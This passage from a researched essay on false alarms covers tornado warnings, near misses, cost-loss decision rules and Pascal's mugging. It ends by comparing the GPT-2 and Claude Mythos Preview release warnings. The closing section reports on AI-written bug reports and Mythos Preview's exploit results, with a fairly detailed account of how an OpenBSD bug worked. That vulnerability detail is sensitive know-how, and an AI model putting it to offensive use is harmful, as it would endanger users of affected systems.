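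In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) analysed four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. Their estimates are uncertain enough to allow a small cry-wolf effect, with the odds of acting up to about 6% lower for every ten-point rise in the ratio, but not one as large as Trainor and colleagues found.

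Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people in places with more false alarms noticed them, trusted the National Weather Service less, and were less inclined to respond to a hypothetical warning (as summarised in Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022, *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency*). Missed tornadoes also reduced trust, so forecasters can't protect their reputations just by issuing fewer warnings.

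| Study | What it measured | Does a higher recorded ratio reduce response? | Do people notice a higher recorded ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries | Yes, by inference | Not studied |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Trust and intentions | Yes, through lower trust | Yes |
| Trainor and colleagues | Reported action, within weeks | Yes | Barely, if at all |
| Lim and colleagues | Reported action, from memory | No | No |

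### The ratio on record and the ratio in people's heads

Most people in these surveys had little idea how many false alarms they had lived through, which counts against the obvious explanation of the cry-wolf effect, that people notice false alarms and lose faith. Lim's respondents estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false alarms, when the real figure for their counties was 87% to 88%, and their guesses had almost no correlation with the actual figures. In Trainor's sample, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, though most of their counties had false alarm ratios above 50%.

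One reason is that the public and forecasters define false alarms differently. The National Weather Service counts a false alarm when no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what "false alarm" meant, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, 35% described one that nobody should have issued, and 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction. Someone who watched a violent storm pass without a tornado may well consider the warning correct. The service has no routine way of announcing that a warning was false, so nobody tells them otherwise.

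Trainor's result is puzzling because the recorded false-alarm ratio predicted what people did, but the ratio they perceived did not. Perhaps false alarms weaken people's habit of sheltering even if they don't keep count. The counties may also have differed in some other way. The 804 people lived in only 17 counties, so the study compares just 17 false-alarm ratios, and the model did not account for each storm's strength. In two of the counties, Tulsa and Denver, the event was a false alarm, and people there may have had less reason to shelter. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about the finding.

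In Lim's study, people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken action. Lim and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but acting on warnings may make people more aware of false alarms. Someone who goes down to the cellar at every warning is more likely to remember the false ones than someone who stays on the sofa. A survey of Nebraska students by Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) found the opposite pattern, so neither result is a firm basis for conclusions.

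Several other differences could explain why the studies disagree. Trainor's interviewers called within weeks, when memories were fresh, but only 11% of the households they tried took part. Lim's respondents were recalling older warnings, and their county ratios were based on an average of only about 13 warnings over five years. With so few warnings, a ratio is partly luck, which would hide any real effect. Smartphone alerts also became common between the two surveys. The deaths that Simmons and Sutter counted depend on whether people had anywhere safe to go as well as whether they believed the warning.

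Demuth and colleagues show how much that can matter. They interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck southern Georgia on 22 January 2017, killing 16 people, 11 of them in two parks of manufactured homes. The survivors had followed the forecasts and tried to judge their danger, but many had no safe place to go. Neither park had a storm shelter. Researchers who knew only that these people had stayed at home might have called them complacent. (The interviews can't reveal what the people who died were thinking.)

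These studies make a modest cry-wolf effect for tornadoes plausible, but its size is very uncertain because the evidence for it comes from comparing places that differ in many ways. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters raised their threshold for warnings, which reduces false alarms but misses more tornadoes. Lim and colleagues drew the opposite lesson and advised forecasters who are unsure to issue the warning.

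### The orange alert in Aude

Officials can also blame the cry-wolf effect too readily. In October 2018, flash floods killed 15 people in Aude, in southern France. *VigiFlood* (Adam, 2020) recounts that forecasters had issued an orange alert, the second-highest level, and raised it to red only after several towns were under water. An interior ministry spokesman said that orange was used so often that people no longer took notice of it.

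But Aude had received only three earlier orange alerts for rain and floods that year. The last, on 9 and 10 October, came with rain that did no harm at the time but soaked the ground and probably made the following week's floods worse. Residents who felt reassured by that alert were mistaken, because the harmless episode, like the drug doses discussed earlier, was a reason for more concern.

### When luck looks like safety

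A near miss can reassure people as much as a false alarm does, even though the hazard was real.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and space contractors to assess a fictional manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft to save time. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, a flaw he had failed to investigate caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had no trouble, and well above the unlucky one, although all three had made the same decisions.

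In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, even though everyone received the same figure for the chance of damage. Surviving a storm is normally some evidence that storms are less dangerous than feared, but these participants already knew the risk, so they learned nothing new about it from the earlier escapes. They seem to have accepted the figure but felt safer anyway.

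A near miss can also make people more cautious. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reported that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost did. How they see it depends largely on whether there is visible evidence of harm. A homeowner whose house came through a hurricane untouched may decide that it can withstand hurricanes. If the same storm dropped a tree where he usually parks his car, he is more likely to buy insurance.

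Foam strikes left plenty of visible damage on the space shuttle, but managers came to accept them. People probably forget how close they were to disaster if they repair the damage and consider the matter closed. It helps to ask what would have happened without one lucky detail, such as the aluminium plate beneath Atlantis's missing tile in 1988.

### A model of evacuation orders

*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do, to study both those who issue warnings and those who receive them. In the model, an authority sees a signal from a detector and decides whether to order an evacuation, and a worker who sees only the order decides whether to leave.

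Suppose a threat is present on 1 occasion in 1,000 and would do $100,000 of harm to a worker who stays. A worker who leaves is safe but loses $200 in time and income. The authority counts the harm in full but counts the worker's $200 loss as only $15, and ordering workers to leave costs it another $5 per worker. The detector is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is a threat.

| What is known | Chance of a threat | Expected harm from staying |
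|---|---|---|
| The detector signals a threat | 0.40% | $399 |
| Nothing beyond the base rate | 0.10% | $100 |
| The detector signals no threat | 0.025% | $25 |

A worker who could see the detector would leave only when it signalled a threat, because the expected harm would then be $399, more than his $200 cost of leaving. The authority would want him to leave even without a signal, because the expected harm would still be $25, more than its own cost of $20. If workers obeyed every order, the authority would therefore always order them to leave. But then the order would carry no information, and a worker who knows only the base rate expects $100 of harm and stays.

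The stable outcome lies in between. The authority gives the order whenever the detector signals a threat, and about 29% of the time when it doesn't. Workers obey about half the time, so about half of them stay even when the threat is real. When the authority gives an order, the chance of a threat is 0.2%, which makes the expected harm from staying $200. Leaving also costs $200, so workers have no reason to prefer either choice.

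A better detector solves the problem. When a detector with 90% accuracy reads no threat, the expected harm is only $11, so the authority no longer wants to evacuate anyone. An evacuation order then always means the detector has signalled a threat, and every worker leaves. The authority must also tell workers that the detector has improved, since they can't see this for themselves.

Raising the cost of an evacuation order has the same effect. If the order costs the authority $11 instead of $5, its total cost is $26, and $25 of expected harm no longer justifies an evacuation. Workers can trust the order because the authority wouldn't pay for it without a real signal. For the same reason, blood supplies near a border are a more convincing sign of an attack than tanks. Rigos and colleagues point out that this is wasteful, since the extra money buys only credibility.

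The paper's numerical example is flawed. It reports partial obedience at 80% accuracy, with a threat present 1 time in 2,000 and $1.5 million of harm to a worker who stays. On those figures, leaving saves a worker about $740 on average even if the order carries no information, and costs him only $200, so he should always obey. The general result still holds, but only if the threat is rare or mild enough that workers would stay if they knew only the base rate, and the authority cares less about their lost time than they do.

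Workers in the model disobey because they correctly understand that the authority gives orders on weak evidence, not because they get tired of alarms or misremember them. The model explains how a cry-wolf effect could arise among reasonable people, but it doesn't show how much of the effect in hospitals or tornado-prone areas has this cause.

### Do probabilities and explanations help?

If a forecaster says "30%" and nothing happens, that isn't a false alarm, so stating the probability should protect trust, and experiments support this. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022), 489 students decided whether to shelter from 40 simulated storms, each with seven updated forecasts. Students who saw a percentage understood the forecasts better, trusted them more and made better decisions than those who saw the usual "watches"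 and "warnings". Students trusted colour codes least, and confused how likely a tornado was with how strong it would be. Gulacsik and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which adding probabilities preserved trust better than reducing the number of false alarms did.

The students were playing for points, and most came from Washington State, where tornadoes are rare. They also saw 40 storms in one sitting, which is more practice with tornadoes than most Georgia residents will get. That gave them a chance to learn that a 30% forecast comes true about three times in ten.

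The case for explaining false alarms afterwards is weaker. The Society Pages reports that social scientists believe it would help to tell people, for example, that a tornado had formed but never touched down. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also recommends openness as a way to reduce scepticism. Trainor's survey provides only weak, mixed evidence. People who thought of false alarms as unjustified tended to say they were more frequent, but the pattern reversed once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Explaining a false alarm is honest and takes little effort, so it is worth trying, but a good test would have to provide explanations in some towns and not others, then compare what people did at the next warning.

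Drills that look like real alarms can do harm. Rigos and colleagues recommend announcing them in advance, because every surprise drill lowers the chance that the next order is genuine. Adam's remedy is a game in which residents play the forecaster and choose the alert level. She tested it with an online questionnaire, which can measure whether players say they will take warnings more seriously, but not whether they will leave home in a flood.

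### Are experts immune?

An expert organisation has some protection against alarm fatigue that a household lacks. It can look up its actual false-alarm ratio instead of guessing, check a warning against other evidence, and require staff to make the first response. American missile-warning officers kept checking their sensors through a long run of false alarms because procedure required it.

Expertise alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. The nurses in Bonafide's study were professionals and still slowed down, and NASA employees were among the people who praised the lucky manager. Knowing the record could even strengthen the cry-wolf effect, because an analyst who knows that 98% of alarms are false has a better reason to discount the next one than a resident who thinks the figure is 39%.

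The evacuation model may fit organisations better than it fits the public. An intelligence agency will take the blame for a missed attack but bears little of the cost of mobilising an army, so ministers have reason to suspect that it warns on weak evidence. They can then discount its warnings even while paying full attention. In that case, better sensors would help, as would showing ministers how strong the evidence is, but telling them to stay alert would not.

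None of these studies followed an organisation through years of false alarms about a rare disaster. Nurses hear hundreds of alarms in a shift, and the students in the experiments made their decisions in minutes. A safety committee may have months to examine a single warning, which gives its members time to correct a first reaction but also to argue about the damage done by the last false alarm. The best evidence on such organisations still comes from individual cases, such as Israel's in 1973, where the effect of the false alarms is hard to separate from other causes.

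## When should one act on a warning that is probably false?

A committee could judge a new warning fairly, unaffected by earlier false alarms, and still conclude that it is probably false. Even then, it might be right to act on the warning, just as most people who buy fire insurance are right to do so even though their houses will probably never burn down.

### The cost-loss threshold

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out what the villagers in Aesop's fable should have done. Let C be the cost of answering the boy's call, L the loss if a wolf comes and nobody answers, and p the probability that there is a wolf. Villagers who answer pay C whether or not there is a wolf. Villagers who stay at work lose L with probability p, an average of pL. Answering therefore costs less on average when

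p > C ÷ L

This ratio is the cost-loss threshold. Roulston and Smith priced an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and the loss of three sheep at $600, which gives a threshold of 10%. The villagers should therefore accept up to nine false alarms for each true one, but in the fable they stop coming after two or three. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, recommend the same rule to people who use weather forecasts.

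Katja Grace's example is a wolf attack a hundred times as bad as the cost of responding. The threshold is then 1%, and up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth accepting for each true one. To check this, one can add up the expenses as CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, does when it measures the value of forecasts: C for every response, whether the alarm was true or false, and L for every miss. If a response costs $60 and an attack costs $6,000, the totals for each true alarm are:

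| False alarms for each true one | Cost of always responding | Cost of never responding |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| 99 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 199 | $12,000 | $6,000 |

The figure of ninety-nine assumes that all the alarms are equally likely to be true. Suppose instead that half the boy's alarms have a 1.9% chance of being true and half have a 0.1% chance. He will still average ninety-nine false alarms for each true one, but the villagers should answer the first group and ignore the second. Someone who warns whenever the chance of danger is at least 1% may also have a much better record than ninety-nine to one, because many of the warnings will be well above that threshold. If their probabilities were spread evenly between 1% and 100%, only about half would be false.

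The rule minimises average cost, which suits people who face many similar decisions and can absorb a bad outcome. The University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* course notes warn that a catastrophe may ruin someone who ignores it because its probability is below the threshold. A farmer might refuse to pay $200 to protect a $10,000 flock from a 1% risk, since the threshold is 2%. If losing the flock would also cost him a $50,000 farm, the true loss is $60,000, the threshold is about 0.3%, and he should pay.

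### Responses that only partly work

So far the response has prevented the whole loss, which is rare. If it prevents only a fraction e of the loss, people who respond pay C and still lose the rest if the hazard is real. Responding is then worthwhile when

p > C ÷ (e × L)

If the villagers usually arrive in time to save only half the sheep, Grace's threshold doubles to 2%, and the limit falls from ninety-nine false alarms for each real one to forty-nine.

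The evacuation model of Rigos and colleagues also accounts for the possibility that some people may not obey. When fewer people obey an order, its benefits shrink, and so do the costs that depend on obedience, such as lost working hours. But the cost of police and emergency crews stays the same, so the probability has to be higher before an order is worth giving.

### Paying for false alarms in credibility

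A false alarm may also make people less likely to respond next time, although the evidence on how much is mixed. Call the cost of that lost trust K. Someone who gives a warning pays K only if the alarm is false, which has probability 1 − p, so the condition for acting becomes

p × e × L > C + (1 − p) × K

Suppose engineers think the dam above a town has a 3% chance of failing this week. A flood would do $100 million of harm, counting both deaths and damage. Evacuating would cost $1 million and prevent half of that harm, because it would protect people but not buildings.

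| What the council takes into account | Threshold | Decision at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of evacuating and the whole loss | 1% | Evacuate |
| Evacuation prevents only half the loss | 2% | Evacuate |
| Each false alarm also costs $1 million in credibility | 3.9% | Don't evacuate |

If the warning has a 3% chance of being true, evacuating saves $1.5 million on average and costs $1 million directly, for a net gain of $500,000. But there is a 97% chance of a false alarm, so evacuating is no longer worthwhile if the credibility lost in a false alarm is worth more than about $515,000.

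People who cite credibility as a reason to keep quiet should have to estimate the cost of losing it. One way is to estimate how much more harm the next real flood would do because of today's false alarm. If the alarm would lead 10% of residents to ignore the next true warning, and there is a 20% chance that a real flood comes before they regain their trust, the cost is 10% × 20% × $50 million, or $1 million. If only 2% would ignore it, the cost is $200,000 and the council should evacuate.

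Failing to warn can also damage credibility, as missed tornadoes did for forecasters. If a flood without a warning would cost the council more than about $16 million in lost trust, the council should evacuate even when each false alarm costs $1 million.

Roulston and Smith modelled how false alarms affect a forecaster who chooses one threshold for all warnings. They assumed that people obey less often when the threshold is lower, because more of the warnings are false. If the response costs 1% of the loss and people are only mildly intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold is about 30%, far above the 1% that the simple rule gives. By the model's formula, about 79% of people obey at the 30% threshold and 40% at the 1% threshold, and the higher threshold more than halves the total cost.

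This argument for staying quiet about improbable hazards assumes that forecasts of 90% are about as common as forecasts of 1%. A forecaster who makes many confident predictions can drop the weak ones without losing much. Roulston and Smith found that raising the threshold saved less than 5% for rare hazards, where confident forecasts hardly ever occur, and for people who are very intolerant of false alarms. They also simply assumed a rate at which obedience falls, and admitted that researchers understood this poorly.

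They recommended publishing the probability. A forecaster who issues only a "warning" has to guess how much a response would burden each listener and how many false alarms each will tolerate. If the forecast gives a figure of 3%, a hospital that needs two days to move its patients can start now, while someone who can leave quickly by car can wait.

### Checking first

The council could have the dam inspected instead of either evacuating the town immediately or doing nothing. Suppose an inspection costs $20,000, finds 90% of real faults, and wrongly reports a fault in 5% of sound dams. Leaving credibility aside, evacuating without an inspection is worthwhile if the probability that the warning is true is above 2%, while an inspection is worthwhile at a much lower probability.

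| Chance that the dam will fail | Cheapest course on average |
|---|---|
| Below 0.16% | Do nothing |
| 0.16% to 16% | Inspect, and evacuate only if the inspector reports a fault |
| Above 16% | Evacuate at once |

At 0.5%, for example, evacuating at once would save $250,000 on average and cost $1 million. If the council orders an inspection first, there is about a 5.4% chance that the inspector will report a fault. Evacuating only if that happens would save $225,000 and cost about $54,000 on average. After paying the inspector, the council would be about $151,000 better off on average than if it did nothing. An inspection can therefore be worthwhile even when the probability of a fault is only a quarter of what would justify evacuating at once.

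A check is worth doing only if some result would change the decision. If the probability is above 16%, the dam would still be too dangerous after a clean report, because the inspector misses too many faults. Delay also makes checking less useful. If half of all failures would happen before the inspector reported, inspecting first would make sense only for probabilities between about 0.3% and 3.3%, a narrower range than without the delay.

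An inspection that finds nothing also needn't become a public false alarm, so it does little damage to trust. Checks were available in several of the earlier cases. American officers telephoned the radar stations, and NASA could have asked for pictures of Columbia's wing. A manager who refuses an easy check because the danger is improbable is demanding a level of probability that should apply only to more disruptive responses.

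### Partial and reversible responses

The council could also lower the reservoir. If that costs $50,000 and would reduce the harm from a failure by $20 million, it is worth doing when the probability of failure is above 0.25%. Evacuating as well would then prevent half of the remaining $80 million, so the threshold for evacuation rises from 2% to 2.5%. Each extra step should be judged by the additional harm it would prevent, because a cheap step may already have prevented much of the loss.

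If two responses cost the same and prevent the same harm, the council should prefer the one it can undo. It can refill a reservoir or call residents home if better evidence shows the warning was false, but it can't restore a dam it has demolished. Reversible measures still cost money for as long as they last, as Israel's Blue-White alert did, so it helps to decide at the start what evidence would end them and when to review them.

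Warnings can also come in degrees. In *Should we cry "wolf"?*, a shepherd sees a wolf the size of a chihuahua. Villagers who hear only "wolf" will expect a big one and decide the shepherd lied. The shepherd would lose less credibility by calling out the size as well.

### Reasons to discount repeated warnings

A safety team that can investigate ten warnings a year and receives forty can't follow a rule under which all forty are worth investigating. Looking into one warning means giving up whatever the team would have found by looking into another. If the tenth-best investigation is worth $500,000, the $151,000 inspection should wait. This is a good reason to rank warnings by how much an investigation is likely to save, but a repeated warning needn't rank low. It might concern the largest loss on the list, and it may be cheap to check because the team already knows the dam.

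A reputation for responding also invites manipulation. If a country mobilises its army at every 1% chance of attack, an enemy can exhaust it by holding exercises. The response encourages the enemy to hold more of them, which makes each alarm less predictive of an attack. But an enemy can just as easily exploit a country that discounts alarms, by holding exercises until it stops reacting and then attacking. A better defence is to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and to penalise false warnings when the source is within reach. This argument applies to warnings about dams, diseases and storms only if somebody with a motive to mislead is issuing them.

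Responding to a warning also does harm. Patients suffer when regulators withdraw a useful drug, and frequent evacuations can drive businesses out of a town, so the tenth evacuation does more harm than the first. These harms belong in C, where they raise the probability needed for action. They aren't evidence that the dam is sound, so anyone who also lowers the estimated probability of failure because of them counts them twice and will respond too rarely.

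Finally, many warners gain from exaggerating, as agencies do when they are blamed for misses but don't bear the burden of responding. Taking their figures at face value would be a mistake, but listeners who know an agency's record can correct for the bias. They can also change who keeps watch. *Unweighted Bayesians get Eaten By Wolves* (2026) criticises the villagers in the fable of the boy who cried wolf because they "updated their beliefs but not their institution". It was reasonable to ignore the boy once they knew he was bad at his job, but not to leave him as the only guard. An organisation that stops listening to a source still needs another way to learn about the hazard.

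### Reasons to keep listening

When a hazard is rare and terrible, most justified warnings about it will be false, and if people punish every false alarm, warners will speak only when it is too late. But a record of false alarms doesn't demonstrate good judgement, because someone who raises alarms at random could have the same record as someone who judges the odds perfectly. To deserve attention, a warner needs other evidence of doing better than the base rate, such as accurate forecasts of smaller events or an inspection that others can repeat.

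If the risk is rising, a history without harm is a poor guide to the next warning, as it is for a patient who keeps increasing his dose. A risk that was well below the threshold for action last year can cross it without triggering a new alarm. Sceptics can fairly ask for separate evidence that the risk is rising, but they should also date each dismissal, because the risk may have changed since. A decision not to evacuate when a dam had a 0.5% chance of failing is no longer sound if the dam has deteriorated and the chance is now 3%.

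The strongest reason to act on a warning that is probably false is that ignoring a true warning can cost far more than acting on a false one. If a wasted evacuation costs $1 million and a missed flood costs $100 million, a council that treats the two mistakes as equally bad will wait far too long. However, the estimate of the loss often comes from the person giving the warning. If that person claims that $100 trillion is at stake, a 1 in 100 million chance of the loss is enough to justify a $1 million response, and hardly anyone can show that a risk is smaller than that.

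### Pascal's mugging

The cost-loss rule would justify acting on any warning if the claimed loss were large enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He observed that a few symbols can describe an enormous number. In Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and adding one more arrow gives a number far too long to write out. So if simpler claims deserve higher probabilities, the stakes in a claim can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

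Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him tenfold the next day. Pascal refuses, so the mugger claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver on any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. That offer is worth 100 happy days on average, and Pascal values his wallet at one, so he hands over the wallet.

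Philosophers have proposed several reasons to refuse a Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for money in return for a huge but very improbable reward. One is that larger promises should be assigned lower probabilities. Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", which lowers a claim's probability in proportion to the number of people whose fate supposedly depends on the listener, since very few people can ever be in such a position. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could also rule out claims that are probable enough to take seriously.

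*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue to test this kind of answer. Pascal names a probability that falls as the reward rises. The mugger replies that his boss will send a crowd of others with the same offer, and that the crowd doubles with each extra day promised. The expected reward is again unlimited. Pascal can choose a formula that makes the probability fall faster, but his only reason would be that he wants to keep his wallet.

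Hiller and Hasan's own answer is that refusing might also bring a reward. Some other being might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for turning the mugger down. Pascal has no more reason to expect bliss from paying than from refusing, so the two possibilities cancel. The mugger misleads him by drawing attention to only one of them. Hiller and Hasan add that the request is itself evidence against the mugger's claim, because a being with such powers would have little need for Pascal's money.

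This answer still counts ordinary small risks, which a rule against small probabilities would ignore. Stepping back from the mugger makes Pascal less likely to be knocked out, and no equal and opposite risk offsets that. Emptying a reservoir makes a flood less likely, for reasons any engineer can explain. The answer's weakness is that the cancellation has to be almost exact. With stakes of 1,000 quadrillion days, an imbalance of 1 in 10 quadrillion brings the problem back. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) uses this weakness to construct a mugger who relies on plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic, and argues that everyday actions have a minute chance of affecting that future. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of these risks cancel too, but that has to be argued case by case.

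A blunter answer is to treat any probability below some cut-off as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli recommended in 1714. But a city that ignored 5,000 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking this year, would have a 39% chance of being hit by at least one. Which risks fall below the cut-off also depends on how finely people divide the possibilities, since any likely event can be split into many unlikely versions. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a version that avoids this second problem by setting aside only the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range and using them only to break ties, but they still find its consequences implausible.

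They also show why every answer is likely to be hard to accept. In one example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then to swap that for a hundred years at a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the man has less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of living any longer. Anyone evaluating such gambles must accept the final ticket, refuse some swap however large the gain, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

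The same choice arises for losses. Someone who accepts every step will prefer many years of certain suffering to a tiny chance of sufficiently many more. One way to avoid this is to say that there is a limit to how bad things can get, so that past some point a bigger disaster is hardly worse. Beckstead and Thomas doubt this, because an extra year of misery doesn't seem less bad when it follows a lot of misery.

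Others give up part of the theory. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, requires people to choose an option only when it gives at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. He argues that, because people are so uncertain about how much value the world contains, this weaker rule supports most ordinary expected-value reasoning but doesn't force anyone to bet on sufficiently tiny probabilities. Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He thinks people may set decision theory aside when huge values make it give absurd results. Most people would probably do this in the alley, but it doesn't tell them how large a value has to be before they stop calculating.

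Few real warnings force anyone to choose between these theories. A 3% chance that a dam will fail is far larger than 1 in 10 quadrillion, and every approach described here would let the council take it seriously. Yudkowsky later said that he had coined the name for what he considered a fallacy, and that people trying to prevent human extinction shouldn't rest their case on tiny probabilities. A warning starts to resemble a mugging when no possible evidence could make the probability low enough to ignore. Another sign is easy to check for. Whenever Pascal doubts him, Bostrom's mugger raises the offer instead of supplying better evidence.

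## Was Claude Mythos a different kind of warning from GPT-2?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and each company said it would hold its model back because people might misuse it. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote OpenAI's announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. Little harm seems to have followed the release of GPT-2, so people who remember it have reason to doubt the later warning.

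### What OpenAI held back

GPT-2 continued text by predicting one word at a time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four possible misuses of such a model: writing misleading news, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and automating spam and phishing. The company published a paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full model, its training data and the training code.

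OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement was less dramatic than its reputation. It doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", although The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributes those words to OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure" that withholding the full model was "the right decision today", and that other researchers could reproduce the work. It also admitted that GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water, and that even on familiar topics only about half its samples were reasonable.

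Over the next nine months, OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. Their size is measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version released | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Concern about fake news, impersonation and spam |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model of similar ability |
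| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

The follow-up reports did find that GPT-2 could deceive people. In August OpenAI cited a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would. In November OpenAI added that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But readers found the full model only slightly more credible than the version already available, scoring it 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72, so holding it back longer would have achieved little. Synced (2019) reported the full model's release on 5 November.

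Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics in the field mostly considered GPT-2 nothing special and saw no reason to withhold it except publicity. Packt Hub quoted the AI researcher Mark Riedl, who called the decision to withhold it "a win-win-win for OpenAI" because secrecy made good work look even better, stopped others from checking it, and let the company talk about saving the world.

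### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

As with the year-2000 problem, the answer depends on which warning one means. The narrow warning was that people would use GPT-2 itself to deceive others on a large scale. That was probably a false alarm. The Decoder, looking back in 2026, says the feared harms never materialised. OpenAI's statement about misuse is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company made it on the day it released the full model and could describe only what people had done with smaller versions and copies.

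OpenAI's caution explains little of why GPT-2 wasn't followed by a flood of fake news. Several other groups had built similar models by August, and anyone could download the full one from November. If only the nine-month delay had prevented the flood, it should have come soon after the full release.

The broader warning, that language models would make it easy to produce deceptive text in bulk, was premature. OpenAI listed faked content and spam among its worries in 2019. By 2025, volunteers who maintain free software were spending hours on confident, detailed and entirely mistaken reports that people had written with AI.

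Neither result should count heavily against the people who issued the warning, because they said only that misuse "could" happen and gave no probability. They did correctly expect their concerns to grow over time.

### The bug reports that improved

The people who received the bogus reports had good reason to stop reading submissions, but would have been wrong to do so. Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. *The pressure*, by Daniel Stenberg, its founder and a lead developer, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. From 2019 the project paid rewards to people who reported vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use. For years more than 15% of the reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, largely because of what maintainers call "AI slop". ITPro (2026) reported that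 the project had received twenty submissions by the time it decided in January to end the scheme, and that none had identified a vulnerability.

The reports changed in March 2026. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, nearly all still involved AI, and 15% to 16% now described real vulnerabilities. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, noticed the same thing. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he said, according to The Decoder.

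Some of the improvement at curl may have come from ending the rewards, which removed a motive for sending rubbish. But that would have reduced the number of reports, which instead rose. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects also told Stenberg they had seen the change. He had asked on social media, where people who had seen no change may not have answered, but the projects included Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel.

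In 2025, a filter that deleted anything written by AI would have been a sensible choice for a maintainer, but it would have been out of date by the spring. Curl's team noticed the change because it kept checking reports. Suppose a maintainer thinks it equally likely that the share of real reports is still 5% and that it has recovered to 15.5%. If six of the next forty reports are real, the odds in favour of a recovery rise to more than 16 to 1. At more than one report a day, forty reports arrive in less than six weeks. But checking them took up almost all of Stenberg's days, and his wife began to worry about his hours.

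The reports improved before Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April, so other models must have produced most of the improvement.

### What Anthropic reported in April 2026

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities and at writing exploits, which are programs that use a vulnerability to make a computer do something it shouldn't. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

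One bug had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When OpenBSD sends data, it keeps a list of the gaps in what the receiving computer has acknowledged. An attacker could send a message that made the system delete the only gap on the list and then add a new one after it. The system crashed when it tried to attach the new gap to the deleted entry. Normally no message can do both, because a number in it would have to be lower than one value and higher than another that is at least as large. But the system compared these numbers by subtraction, and a sufficiently distant number made the result overflow, so both comparisons came out true. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, which produced this and several dozen other findings and cost under $20,000 in total.

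The best-known result concerned Firefox. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript and succeeded in exploiting them twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. According to a footnote, the target was a copy of one Firefox process without the browser's sandbox, which confines a compromised page, or its other defences.

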